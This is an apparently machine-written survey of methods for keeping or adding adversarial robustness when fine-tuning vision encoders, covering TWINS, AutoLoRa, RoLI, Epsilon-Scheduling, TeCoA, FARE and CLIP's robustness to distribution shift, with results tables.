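**Distillation.** Shafahi and colleagues wanted the higher clean accuracy of full fine-tuning without the loss of robustness. They added a penalty for moving away from the original encoder's features:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(x,y) + \lambda\,\|h(x)-h_0(x)\|_2$$

Here h₀ is the original robust encoder, h is the encoder during fine-tuning, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The method uses only clean images, so it needs no attacks. The team could also compute h₀(x) once for each training image and store it. The table shows the results of fine-tuning a robust CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10.

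| Strength λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| frozen encoder | 72.1% | 17.7% |

With almost no penalty, the encoder lost its robustness. With λ = 0.005, it was about as robust as the frozen encoder and seven points more accurate on clean images, but its robust accuracy was still far below the 45.8% from adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The penalty compares features on clean images only, so nothing directly forces them to stay stable under attack. They may stay stable because the weights start out robust and the penalty keeps the encoder's behaviour close to where it began.

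The same idea worked less well when fine-tuning already included attacks. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that a similar penalty improved neither clean nor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 classes, it slightly raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. They suspect the penalty restricted learning too much.

The paper's own method, TWINS, preserves much less of the original encoder. It keeps only the averages and typical spreads that batch normalisation layers use to rescale features, which ordinary fine-tuning replaces. TWINS trains two copies of the network that share all their other weights. The first copy keeps the pre-training averages and spreads, while the second computes them from the current batch. Each copy processes half of the batch's adversarial examples, and their combined loss updates the shared weights. After training, the developer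 keeps only the second copy, which has adapted to the new task.

Across five tasks, TWINS beat plain adversarial fine-tuning by an average of 1.2 points in robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 2.2 points in clean accuracy. Robust accuracy rose by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 but fell slightly on two tasks. Much of the CIFAR-100 gain seems to come from less overfitting. Under PGD-10, robust accuracy peaked during training at 31.6% for TWINS and 31.4% for plain fine-tuning, then fell to 31.1% and 28.5% by the end. A developer who tests regularly and stops training at the right time might therefore get most of this benefit without TWINS.

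*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) found that the two goals of the TRADES loss, clean accuracy and stability under attack, pull the encoder's weights in very different directions during fine-tuning, which makes training unstable. It gives the clean-accuracy goal its own small set of weights.

This side branch is a low-rank update, the product of two thin matrices, added to the encoder's existing weights. A full update to a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix has a million numbers, but a 1,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 1,000 matrix together have only 16,000. Clean images pass through the encoder with the branch added, and their loss changes the branch but not the encoder. Adversarial examples pass through the encoder alone, which learns to give the correct label and to match the branch's predictions for the clean image. The developer discards the branch after training, so it doesn't slow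 down the finished model. AutoLoRa also adjusts the learning rate and the balance between the goals automatically.

The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, starting from a ResNet-50 adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet.

| Task | TRADES fine-tuning | TWINS | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.3% | 28.4% | 29.5% |
| textures | 23.4% | 23.9% | 25.6% |
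| dog breeds | 12.7% | 14.4% | 17.4% |
| bird species | 23.1% | 23.7% | 24.4% |
| Caltech-256 | 42.2% | 42.3% | 42.6% |

AutoLoRa is the most robust on every task, but its average advantage over TRADES fine-tuning is only 1.7 points. The team chose the best version of each model by its PGD-10 accuracy on the test images, which probably makes the numbers in all three columns a little too high.

The choice of starting encoder mattered more. Xu and colleagues ran AutoLoRa on ResNet-18 encoders pre-trained with different perturbation budgets, always fine-tuning and testing at 8/255. On the texture task, accuracy under PGD-10 was 9.6% with an ordinary encoder, 24.4% with one pre-trained at 1/255, and 27.6% with one pre-trained at 8/255. Pre-training at 1/255 therefore gave most of the benefit on this task, but less than half of the benefit on CIFAR-100.

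A new final layer usually starts with random weights, so the first updates can change the encoder arbitrarily and damage its robust features. Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI) first trains the new layer on adversarial examples while the encoder is frozen, then adversarially fine-tunes the whole network. This resembles Nern and colleagues' two-step procedure, with adversarial training in both steps.

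*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) reports that using clean images in the first step lowered robust accuracy by about 2.5 points. RoLI and the clean-image version were both more robust than starting from a random layer, but RoLI was the slowest because it runs attacks twice. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that this time can be reduced, because single-step FGSM attacks worked about as well as PGD in the first step on a dog-breed task. In the second step, training with PGD gave slightly more robustness but took more computation.

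Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that TWINS, AutoLoRa and RoLI all assume a robust encoder. With an ordinary encoder, RoLI's adversarial linear probe fails badly and gives the second step a poor starting point.

### Do robust encoders also give better clean accuracy?

Even a developer who expects no attacks might benefit from a robust encoder. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on clean images from 12 other tasks. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet, but with frozen encoders they were at least as accurate as the ordinary ones on all 12 tasks. Robust encoders raised accuracy from 38.5% to 44.2% on aircraft variants and from 60.1% to 81.2% on CIFAR-100.

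The advantage mostly disappeared with full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the aircraft task was 86.3% with a robust encoder and 86.2% with an ordinary one, and the largest gain on any task was three points, on CIFAR-100. One possible reason robust encoders did better when frozen is that adversarial training discourages a network from relying on faint patterns that people can't see. Features that don't depend on those patterns may be more useful for other tasks.

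Shafahi and colleagues had found the opposite, with robust frozen encoders less accurate on clean images in every comparison. The amount of robustness may partly explain the disagreement. Salman and colleagues tried several perturbation budgets and used the best for each task. The best Euclidean budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other tasks. Some tasks, such as distinguishing similar aircraft, require fine detail that strong adversarial training may teach a network to ignore. When the team removed this detail by shrinking all the images to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them, the best budgets became much more similar.

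The frozen ordinary encoders used as baselines also scored differently on CIFAR-10, with 81.3% for Salman and colleagues and 90.5% for Shafahi and colleagues. Some of the large gains on CIFAR may therefore be due to how each team trained its final layer.

Yamada and Otani fine-tuned four of the robust networks that Salman and colleagues had released, and found that those trained against stronger attacks did worse at object detection and segmentation on clean images. An encoder trained against weak attacks may therefore be a good choice for clean accuracy, but it may offer little protection against stronger attacks.

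### Can robustness transfer without any fine-tuning?

ΔCLIP can classify attacked images from new tasks without fine-tuning if someone describes the classes in words. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, a theoretical study that Soichiro Kumano published in October 2026, examines in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from labelled examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

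Each artificial task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and generates examples by

$$x = y\,U a,\qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$$

Here, a is a list of d random numbers with average μ, and Σ describes how noisy they are. U is a random rotation that changes from task to task, while μ and Σ stay the same. The transformer receives N clean labelled examples and must classify one more, which an attacker may have altered. The Euclidean length of the change must be smaller than the length of μ, or the attacker could cancel the difference between the classes.

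If the rotation is known, the most robust classifier possible gives the entries of a the weights

$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose there are two entries. The first averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second is the better guide on clean examples, but a change of just over 0.2 reverses its sign. The table compares the best classifier for clean examples with the best one for an attacker whose budget is about 0.28.

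| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 40% |
| τ = 0.25 | 0.80 and 0.77 | 88% | 79% |

The robust classifier relies much less on the precise but fragile second entry. It loses about ten points of clean accuracy but gains almost forty points of robust accuracy.

With enough adversarial pre-training, the gap between the transformer's robust accuracy and that of the best robust classifier shrinks as 1/N. The transformer needs at least as many layers as there are different noise levels among the directions that separate the classes, so two layers are enough for the example above. Ordinary pre-training is enough only when all directions are equally noisy, because τ then just rescales the weights and both classifiers make the same predictions.

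The proof assumes a transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention and an attacker who can change only the example being classified, not the labelled ones. The most restrictive assumption is that new tasks are rotated copies of those used in pre-training, with the same signal and noise. Real tasks can differ from the pre-training data in ways that make the features unstable. For example, Nern and colleagues' frozen ImageNet encoder scored 0% under attack on Fashion-MNIST.

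## Can an ordinary pre-trained model be made robust during fine-tuning?

Most encoders that developers can download had no adversarial training, so robustness often has to come from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can provide a good deal of it, depending on the method. Attacking an ordinary encoder at full strength from the start may prevent it from learning the task at all. Introducing the attacks gradually usually avoids this, but starting with a robust encoder still gives better protection on some tasks.

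### Why the standard method can fail

Ngnawé and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned six ordinary encoders on five tasks: aircraft variants, car models, bird species, dog breeds and Caltech-256. They first used the standard method, which keeps the perturbation budget fixed throughout training. Each run lasted 50 epochs, or passes over the training images.

Clean accuracy fell even with small budgets. In tests with two of the encoders, a budget of 1/255 lowered it by up to 14 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and a budget of 4/255 lowered it by at least 10. On the aircraft task at 4/255, none of the six encoders got above 8.4%.

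The training curves suggest that final accuracy may be low because learning starts late. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images rises from the first epoch. With a fixed budget of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on cars and sometime after epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy (correlation above 0.9).

During the first 20 epochs on cars, the loss on clean images was almost as high as the loss on attacked ones, as one would expect if the network gave nearly the same answer for every picture. An attacker can't change such an answer, but it is useless for identifying cars. An ordinary encoder can tell cars apart only with features that the attack easily disrupts, so the early updates may suppress those features before the network has learned to use them.

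Unstable updates can cause a similar failure. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* that the gradient for the weights became extremely large at the start of adversarial fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ViT-B stayed at 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. With gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient, the same encoder reached 85.5% on clean images and 48.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

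### Raising the budget gradually

Ngnawé and colleagues' remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, lets the encoder learn the task before it has to resist attacks. If ε_g is the final budget, the budget in epoch t is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37. With a final budget of 4/255, the encoder trains on clean images until epoch 12, on images changed by up to about 1.3/255 in epoch 20, and on images changed by up to the full 4/255 from epoch 37 until the end.

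The largest improvement was on the cars task, with a ConvNeXt pre-trained like CLIP on two billion image-text pairs. With a fixed budget of 4/255, it reached 2.8% accuracy on clean images and 1.6% under attack. The schedule raised these to 90.9% and 74.1%. The next table shows averages over all six encoders at 4/255.

| Task | Fixed budget, clean | Fixed budget, robust | Schedule, clean | Schedule, robust |
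|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft variants | 6.4% | 3.5% | 69.2% | 29.8% |
| car models | 25.7% | 14.2% | 82.4% | 45.3% |
| bird species | 47.2% | 23.6% | 77.4% | 34.6% |
| dog breeds | 46.0% | 18.8% | 70.8% | 21.5% |
| Caltech-256 | 65.4% | 43.0% | 81.0% | 48.9% |

These robust accuracies come from ten steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size automatically. The full AutoAttack is stronger, but it lowered accuracy by only about one more point when the team ran it on four of the models trained with the schedule. The team chose the learning rate for the fixed budget and reused it for the schedule, so better tuning does not explain the schedule's advantage.

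The schedule should also save some computation, since an epoch against a seven-step attack takes about as much as eight ordinary ones. If the developer skips the attack during the 12 epochs when the budget is zero, the 50 epochs take as much computation as 12 × 1 + 38 × 8 = 316 ordinary epochs instead of 400, or about a fifth less.

The gradual increase was essential. The table shows the results of varying the schedule for a Swin-B encoder on the cars task, again at 4/255.

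| Budget is zero until epoch | Full budget from epoch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no delay | start | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| no delay | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

Switching directly from clean images to the full budget at epoch 12 destroyed what the encoder had learned, and the encoder never recovered. Spending half of the training on clean images left it too little time to become robust. Reaching the full budget at epoch 25 suited this encoder better than the standard schedule, with robust accuracy 5.4 points higher and clean accuracy 3.6 points lower. Choosing a random budget in each epoch often failed, probably because some early epochs had large budgets.

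### Measuring accuracy over a range of budgets

At the full budget of 4/255, fine-tuning with a fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy than the schedule for 9 of the 30 combinations of encoder and task. All nine were on the birds, dogs or Caltech-256 tasks, where fine-tuning with a fixed budget had not failed completely.

To compare models in such cases, Ngnawé and colleagues propose a measure called expected robustness, which averages accuracy over every budget from zero to the maximum:

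$$\text{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\text{Acc}_\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon$$

In practice, they measure accuracy at steps of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines, so the first and last values count half. If a model scores 80% on clean images and 70%, 60%, 45% and 30% at budgets of 1/255 to 4/255, its expected robustness is (40 + 70 + 60 + 45 + 15) / 4 = 57.5%.

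On the dogs task, for example, an ordinary ConvNeXt trained with the fixed budget scored 68.9% on clean images and 31.6% at 4/255. With the schedule, it scored 78.4% and 26.3%, and its expected robustness was 53.2% rather than 50.6%. Expected robustness was higher with the schedule for all 30 combinations.

Whether that makes it the better choice depends on the attacker. The average is a suitable measure for a system that receives mostly unmodified images and occasional attacks of varying strength. But an attacker who can change each brightness value by 4/255 has no reason to stop at 1/255, and the ConvNeXt trained with the fixed budget is safer against that attacker. Clean accuracy, the schedule's main strength, also raises expected robustness.

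### Is a robust encoder still better?

The schedule narrows the gap between ordinary and robust encoders but does not always close it. The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at 4/255, for three ConvNeXt encoders. The robust encoder was adversarially trained on ImageNet.

| Task | Ordinary encoder, schedule | Encoder trained on captions, schedule | Robust encoder, fixed budget |
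|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft variants | 78.4% / 38.0% | 81.7% / 50.7% | 78.3% / 62.0% |
| car models | 88.9% / 57.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
| Caltech-256 | 89.4% / 61.5% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 85.2% / 67.1% |

On cars, the encoder trained on captions beat the robust one in both columns, perhaps because web pages often name a car's model. On aircraft, the robust encoder was 11 points ahead under attack, even though it had seen far fewer images. The schedule is less useful for an encoder that is already robust. On aircraft, it lowered the robust ConvNeXt's accuracy under attack from 62.0% to 49.7% and raised clean accuracy by only two points.

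*A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives a broader comparison of 1,440 fine-tuned models, covering every combination of 40 encoders, two losses, three ways of fine-tuning and six small tasks. The training sets range from 1,020 photographs of flowers to 6,922 of cars. Every model was trained with a fixed budget of 4/255.

The benchmark runs five tests on each model per task, using clean images, corrupted images and three types of attack. It adds up the accuracies, counting 100% as 1, for a maximum score of 30. It also ranks the models on each test and combines the ranks.

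Robust encoders took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs, and again when it changed only the final layer. But scores were low in both settings. The highest after five epochs was 7.7, and the top-ranked model with a frozen encoder scored 9.1. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the top-ranked model was an ordinary ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21K (called ImageNet-22k in the benchmark). It scored 19.8, an average accuracy of 66% over the 30 tests. The best robust encoder came ninth.

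The winning encoder was also pre-trained on about ten times as many images as the robust ones, so it is fairer to compare pairs with the same architecture and pre-training images. The benchmark contains five such pairs, and the table gives their total scores after 50 epochs with the TRADES loss.

| Architecture | Ordinary encoder | Robust encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| DeiT-S, a small vision transformer | 6.9 | 13.2 |
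| ConvNeXt-T | 15.6 | 14.7 |
| ViT-B | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 16.4 | 16.6 |

The robust encoder did better in three pairs and the ordinary one in two. For ConvNeXt-B, robust pre-training made almost no difference, while pre-training on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet raised the ordinary encoder's score by 3.4, or about 11 percentage points per test. A ConvNeXt-B trained on captions did nearly as well, scoring 19.4.

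Differences in tuning may explain some of these gaps. Each combination had the same computing time to find good settings, so slower networks were tested with fewer settings. The total score also gives clean and corrupted images two fifths of the weight, so an ordinary encoder can match a robust one on the total and still be easier to attack, as on Ngnawé and colleagues' aircraft task.

The results suggest that a developer choosing between an adversarially trained ImageNet encoder and an ordinary encoder trained on more data should consider the ordinary one, provided there is time for 50 epochs of fine-tuning. The benchmark includes no robust encoders trained on web images, and its largest networks have only about 90 million weights, so it doesn't establish how well such an encoder would do.

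The choice of loss may also affect how well ordinary encoders do. On average, TRADES gave better results than standard adversarial training. Its first term always trains on clean images, which may reduce the delay that Ngnawé and colleagues observed, although neither team tested this explanation.

### Ordinary weights as a starting point on ImageNet

Four of the benchmark's five robust encoders began as ordinary ImageNet models, so robust and ordinary encoders are less separate than the comparison implies. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) describes the training of those four.

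Singh and colleagues compared networks that started from random weights with networks that started from weights produced by standard ImageNet training. They then trained both adversarially on ImageNet for 50 epochs, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Across six networks, starting from the pre-trained weights raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points and clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4 points. For a small vision transformer, robust accuracy rose from 31.8% to 39.1%. The comparison does not account for the computation used in pre-training, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

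Starting from ordinary pre-trained weights also made it possible to use heavy augmentation, which distorts, mixes and partly erases the training images. With this augmentation, training failed when a ConvNeXt started from random weights. When ConvNeXt-T started from ordinary pre-trained weights, the augmentation raised its robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%. Extending the training to 300 epochs raised it to 48.6%.

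The ordinary weights are not robust, but they already separate the classes, so the network does not have to learn the task and learn to resist attacks at the same time. Singh and colleagues found a similar benefit from increasing the perturbation size in stages. They took networks trained at 4/255 and fine-tuned them at 8/255 for 25 epochs. The largest reached 33.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 28.7% for the best earlier network, which was trained at 8/255 from scratch. The two networks differ in architecture, which may explain part of the gap.

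Mo and colleagues found an even larger effect on two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes). Starting from ordinary ImageNet weights raised the robust accuracy of vision transformers by about 16 points on average. Without those weights, a ViT-B withstood attacks on only about 30% of its own training images, so it was underfitting rather than overfitting.

In both studies, ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-21K was no better than ordinary pre-training on ImageNet. In three tests by Singh and colleagues, switching from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K changed robust accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. AdvXL, by contrast, gained from ImageNet-21K by using its images in adversarial training.

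### Does the amount of task data explain the different results?

A fixed budget worked for Singh and colleagues on ImageNet's 1.28 million images and for Mo and colleagues on CIFAR-10's 50,000. It failed for Ngnawé and colleagues on the aircraft task, which has 3,334 training images. The amount of data seems a natural explanation for the difference, and some evidence supports it.

A small dataset also means fewer updates, since every run lasted 50 epochs. Counting repeats, the cars run had used about 173,000 images (25 × 6,922) by the time it began to learn, while the entire aircraft run used only 167,000 (50 × 3,334). The aircraft run may have ended too soon, in which case more epochs would help even without more photographs.

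The amount of training data could also explain why pre-training on ImageNet-21K helped in the benchmark of small tasks but not in adversarial training on ImageNet. A network can learn most of the features it needs during adversarial training when it has a million labelled images, but it depends more on pre-training when it has only a few thousand.

However, the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. On the same cars dataset, with the same fixed budget, an ordinary ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet-21K and then ImageNet reached 69.6% clean accuracy, while a ConvNeXt trained on captions reached 2.8%. This difference must come from the encoder or from how well the training settings suited it.

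Similarity to the pre-training task matters too. Imagenette has about a hundredth of ImageNet's images, but Ngnawé and colleagues' Swin-B reached 97.2% clean accuracy and 85.1% robust accuracy on it with a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255. The schedule raised these by 1.5 and 0.4 points. Swin-B had already learned these ten classes from ImageNet's labels, so it had little new to learn during fine-tuning.

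Existing comparisons suggest that a fixed budget is most likely to fail when a task has few images, its classes look alike and the encoder has not already learned to separate them. However, these comparisons change the task, the number of classes and the training settings along with the amount of data. A direct test of the effect of dataset size would be to fine-tune one encoder on different fractions of the same dataset while keeping the number of updates constant.

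### Can single-step attacks make fine-tuning cheaper?

Adversarial fine-tuning needs much less compute than adversarial pre-training, but it can still take several times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* gives timings for a Swin-B fine-tuned on Caltech-256 for 40 epochs. Ordinary full fine-tuning took 2.3 hours on one GPU, training against the single-step attack FGSM took 3.9 hours, and training against PGD-7 took 13.5 hours.

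The main risk with FGSM is catastrophic overfitting, which happened to a ResNet-50 trained from random weights on Caltech-256 at 8/255. It did not happen during fine-tuning at 4/255 or 8/255 in any test across five datasets. For Swin-B, using FGSM instead of PGD-7 lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.4 points on average at 4/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255. Full fine-tuning showed catastrophic overfitting at 12/255, but training only the final layer remained stable up to 32/255.

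All of these encoders had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet, which may be why they were stable. If so, an ordinary encoder might not be. Singh and colleagues got a more encouraging result starting from ordinary weights. They trained a ConvNeXt-T variant on ImageNet at 4/255 with a one-step attack, and it reached 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.5% when trained with a two-step attack. That is one network on a large dataset, so a developer with a small task should still check the model regularly with a multi-step attack.

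### Making CLIP robust after pre-training

Fine-tuning CLIP for one task removes much of its flexibility. Two methods, TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) and FARE (Schlarmann et al., 2024), are instead designed to make CLIP's image encoder robust while keeping its ability to classify images from written descriptions. Both fine-tune the image encoder briefly on ImageNet and leave the text encoder unchanged.

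TeCoA uses ImageNet's labels. The text encoder turns a phrase for each class c into features t_c, and the image encoder f learns to match an attacked image to the phrase for its correct class y:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\gamma\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\cdot t_y}}{\sum_c e^{\gamma\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\cdot t_c}}\right]$$

This is standard adversarial training with the class phrases in place of a new final layer. CLIP already classifies most ImageNet pictures correctly from such phrases, so the encoder does not have to learn the task from scratch. That may be why TeCoA works with a fixed budget. Ngnawé and colleagues' encoders, by contrast, started with a random final layer.

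FARE uses no labels or text. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, f₀, and trains the new one to give an attacked image the features that the original gave the clean image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2\right]$$

If this distance is small for every permitted δ, the encoder's features are stable under attack. They also stay close to CLIP's original features, so the existing text encoder still works with them. Shafahi and colleagues used a similar penalty to preserve a robust encoder, but it compared features on clean images only. FARE has to include attacked images because the original CLIP encoder is not robust.

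Wang and colleagues compared both methods with their own ΔCLIP, which was adversarially trained throughout pre-training. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. The budget in each row's name is the one used in fine-tuning, and all the test attacks used 4/255.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Drawings, clean | Drawings, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
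| ordinary CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 61.0% | 0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 59.7% | 22.3% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.7% | 30.9% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1% | 35.7% | 58.4% | 32.6% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 54.2% | 34.3% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 68.3% | 57.4% |

TeCoA is more robust than FARE on ImageNet, but it has an advantage there because it was trained on ImageNet's labels. With a budget of 2/255, its clean accuracy is higher than ordinary CLIP's, so the test is not really zero-shot. At 4/255, TeCoA's lead over FARE under attack shrinks from 7.1 points on ImageNet to 3.4 on drawings.

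FARE keeps more of CLIP's other abilities than TeCoA does. An ordinary CLIP of the same size found the right caption for a photograph from the COCO collection 56.4% of the time, compared with 45.9% for FARE and 32.9% for TeCoA after fine-tuning at 4/255. TeCoA's loss only rewards separating ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the encoder can lose details that aren't needed to tell those classes apart. FARE's loss penalises any change to the features of an ImageNet picture, including details irrelevant to its class.

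ΔCLIP beats TeCoA by 17.5 points on ImageNet, but adversarial pre-training may not account for all of that lead. ΔCLIP's image encoder has about twice as many weights as the TeCoA and FARE encoders, takes larger images, learned from about three times as many image-text pairs and finished its training with a larger budget. Isolating the effect of adversarial pre-training would require applying TeCoA or FARE to an ordinary model with ΔCLIP's architecture and data.

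More varied fine-tuning data might also close part of the gap, as the gains that *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports from noisy web data suggest. But tests at 1/255 are not enough to determine how close the method would come to ΔCLIP's 60.0% at 4/255.

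## Does fine-tuning erase robustness to new kinds of images?

Fine-tuning usually makes a pre-trained model more accurate on images like those in the new task, but often makes it less accurate on other kinds, such as drawings or photographs from unusual angles. CLIP can lose anywhere from a point or two of accuracy to nearly all of its earlier ability. The loss depends largely on how much fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and developers can avoid most of it with little extra effort. These results mostly concern natural distribution shift and provide little evidence about adversarial attacks.

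### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that robustness measurements should control for accuracy on ordinary test images. In their example, one classifier scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

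They tested 204 ImageNet models, 78 of them with ordinary training on ImageNet alone, and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted collection against its accuracy on ImageNet. On most collections the 78 ordinary models fell close to a straight line, after the team rescaled each accuracy p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

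Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted images, and β is the value of acc₂ that the line predicts.

Two ordinary models give a rough version of the line. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. A ResNet-18 scores 69.8% on ImageNet and 57.3% on ImageNetV2, and a ResNet-50 scores 80.3% and 69.5%. In log-odds, the line runs from (0.838, 0.294) to (1.405, 0.824), with a slope of about 0.93.

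The largest CLIP model scores 76.2% on ImageNet by zero-shot classification, or 1.164 in log-odds. For ImageNetV2, the line predicts 0.294 + 0.93 × (1.164 − 0.838) ≈ 0.60, or about 64.5% accuracy. CLIP scores 70.1%, so its effective robustness is between five and six points. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) makes a simpler comparison that fits this result. It notes that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. CLIP's lead is much larger on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, where extrapolating from the same two ResNets gives a predicted accuracy of 24.7% and CLIP scores 60.2%, about 36 points higher.

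Earlier models had shown far less effective robustness than this on ordinary photographs. Among those trained on far more data than ImageNet, Taori and colleagues measured 1.5 points for several networks that Facebook trained on Instagram images and 1.1 for Noisy Student. Another network, trained on the same 300 million Google images as Noisy Student, had slightly negative effective robustness.

Adversarial training did not help much either. Robustness to PGD attacks was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and corruption robustness was only weakly correlated with it (0.24). Adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points above the line on a test that takes each model's worst result among neighbouring video frames. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary ones, because they started from a lower accuracy.

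### What CLIP loses when it learns ImageNet

Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet with a linear probe. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, while average accuracy on five test sets with distribution shifts fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tested full fine-tuning.

| Test images | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
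|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| average of the five shifted collections | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% |

The small drop in average accuracy understates the loss of effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, the linear probe gained almost six points to reach 75.9%, but a model with 85.4% on ImageNet should score about 76% there according to the rough line, so CLIP's advantage had disappeared. On drawings, the advantage shrank from about 36 points to about 23. These estimates are only approximate because they extend the line beyond the more accurate of the two ResNets.

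Because the encoder is frozen, the probe's new layer must cause the entire loss of robustness. That layer probably gives weight to any features that separate the classes in ImageNet's photographs, including backgrounds and textures that drawings lack.

The amount of robustness lost also depends on training settings. Wortsman and colleagues found that changing the learning rate for a smaller CLIP model could shift ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy under distribution shift by as much as 8 points. A developer who chooses settings using only images from the new task can't see that difference.

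### How fine-tuning distorts features

Full fine-tuning did more damage than a linear probe in the table above. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why with a model of two linear layers. The encoder is a matrix B that turns an input x into features Bx, and the final layer v turns the features into a number, vᵀBx. During full fine-tuning with squared error, the gradient for the encoder is

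$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i \big(v^\top B x_i-y_i\big)\,v\,x_i^\top$$

where x_i is a training input and y_i its correct output. The gradient is built entirely from training inputs. If a direction u is perpendicular to all of them, the product of the gradient with u is zero, so training never changes Bu. The encoder changes how it treats familiar inputs and leaves its treatment of unfamiliar ones as it was, while both share the same final layer.

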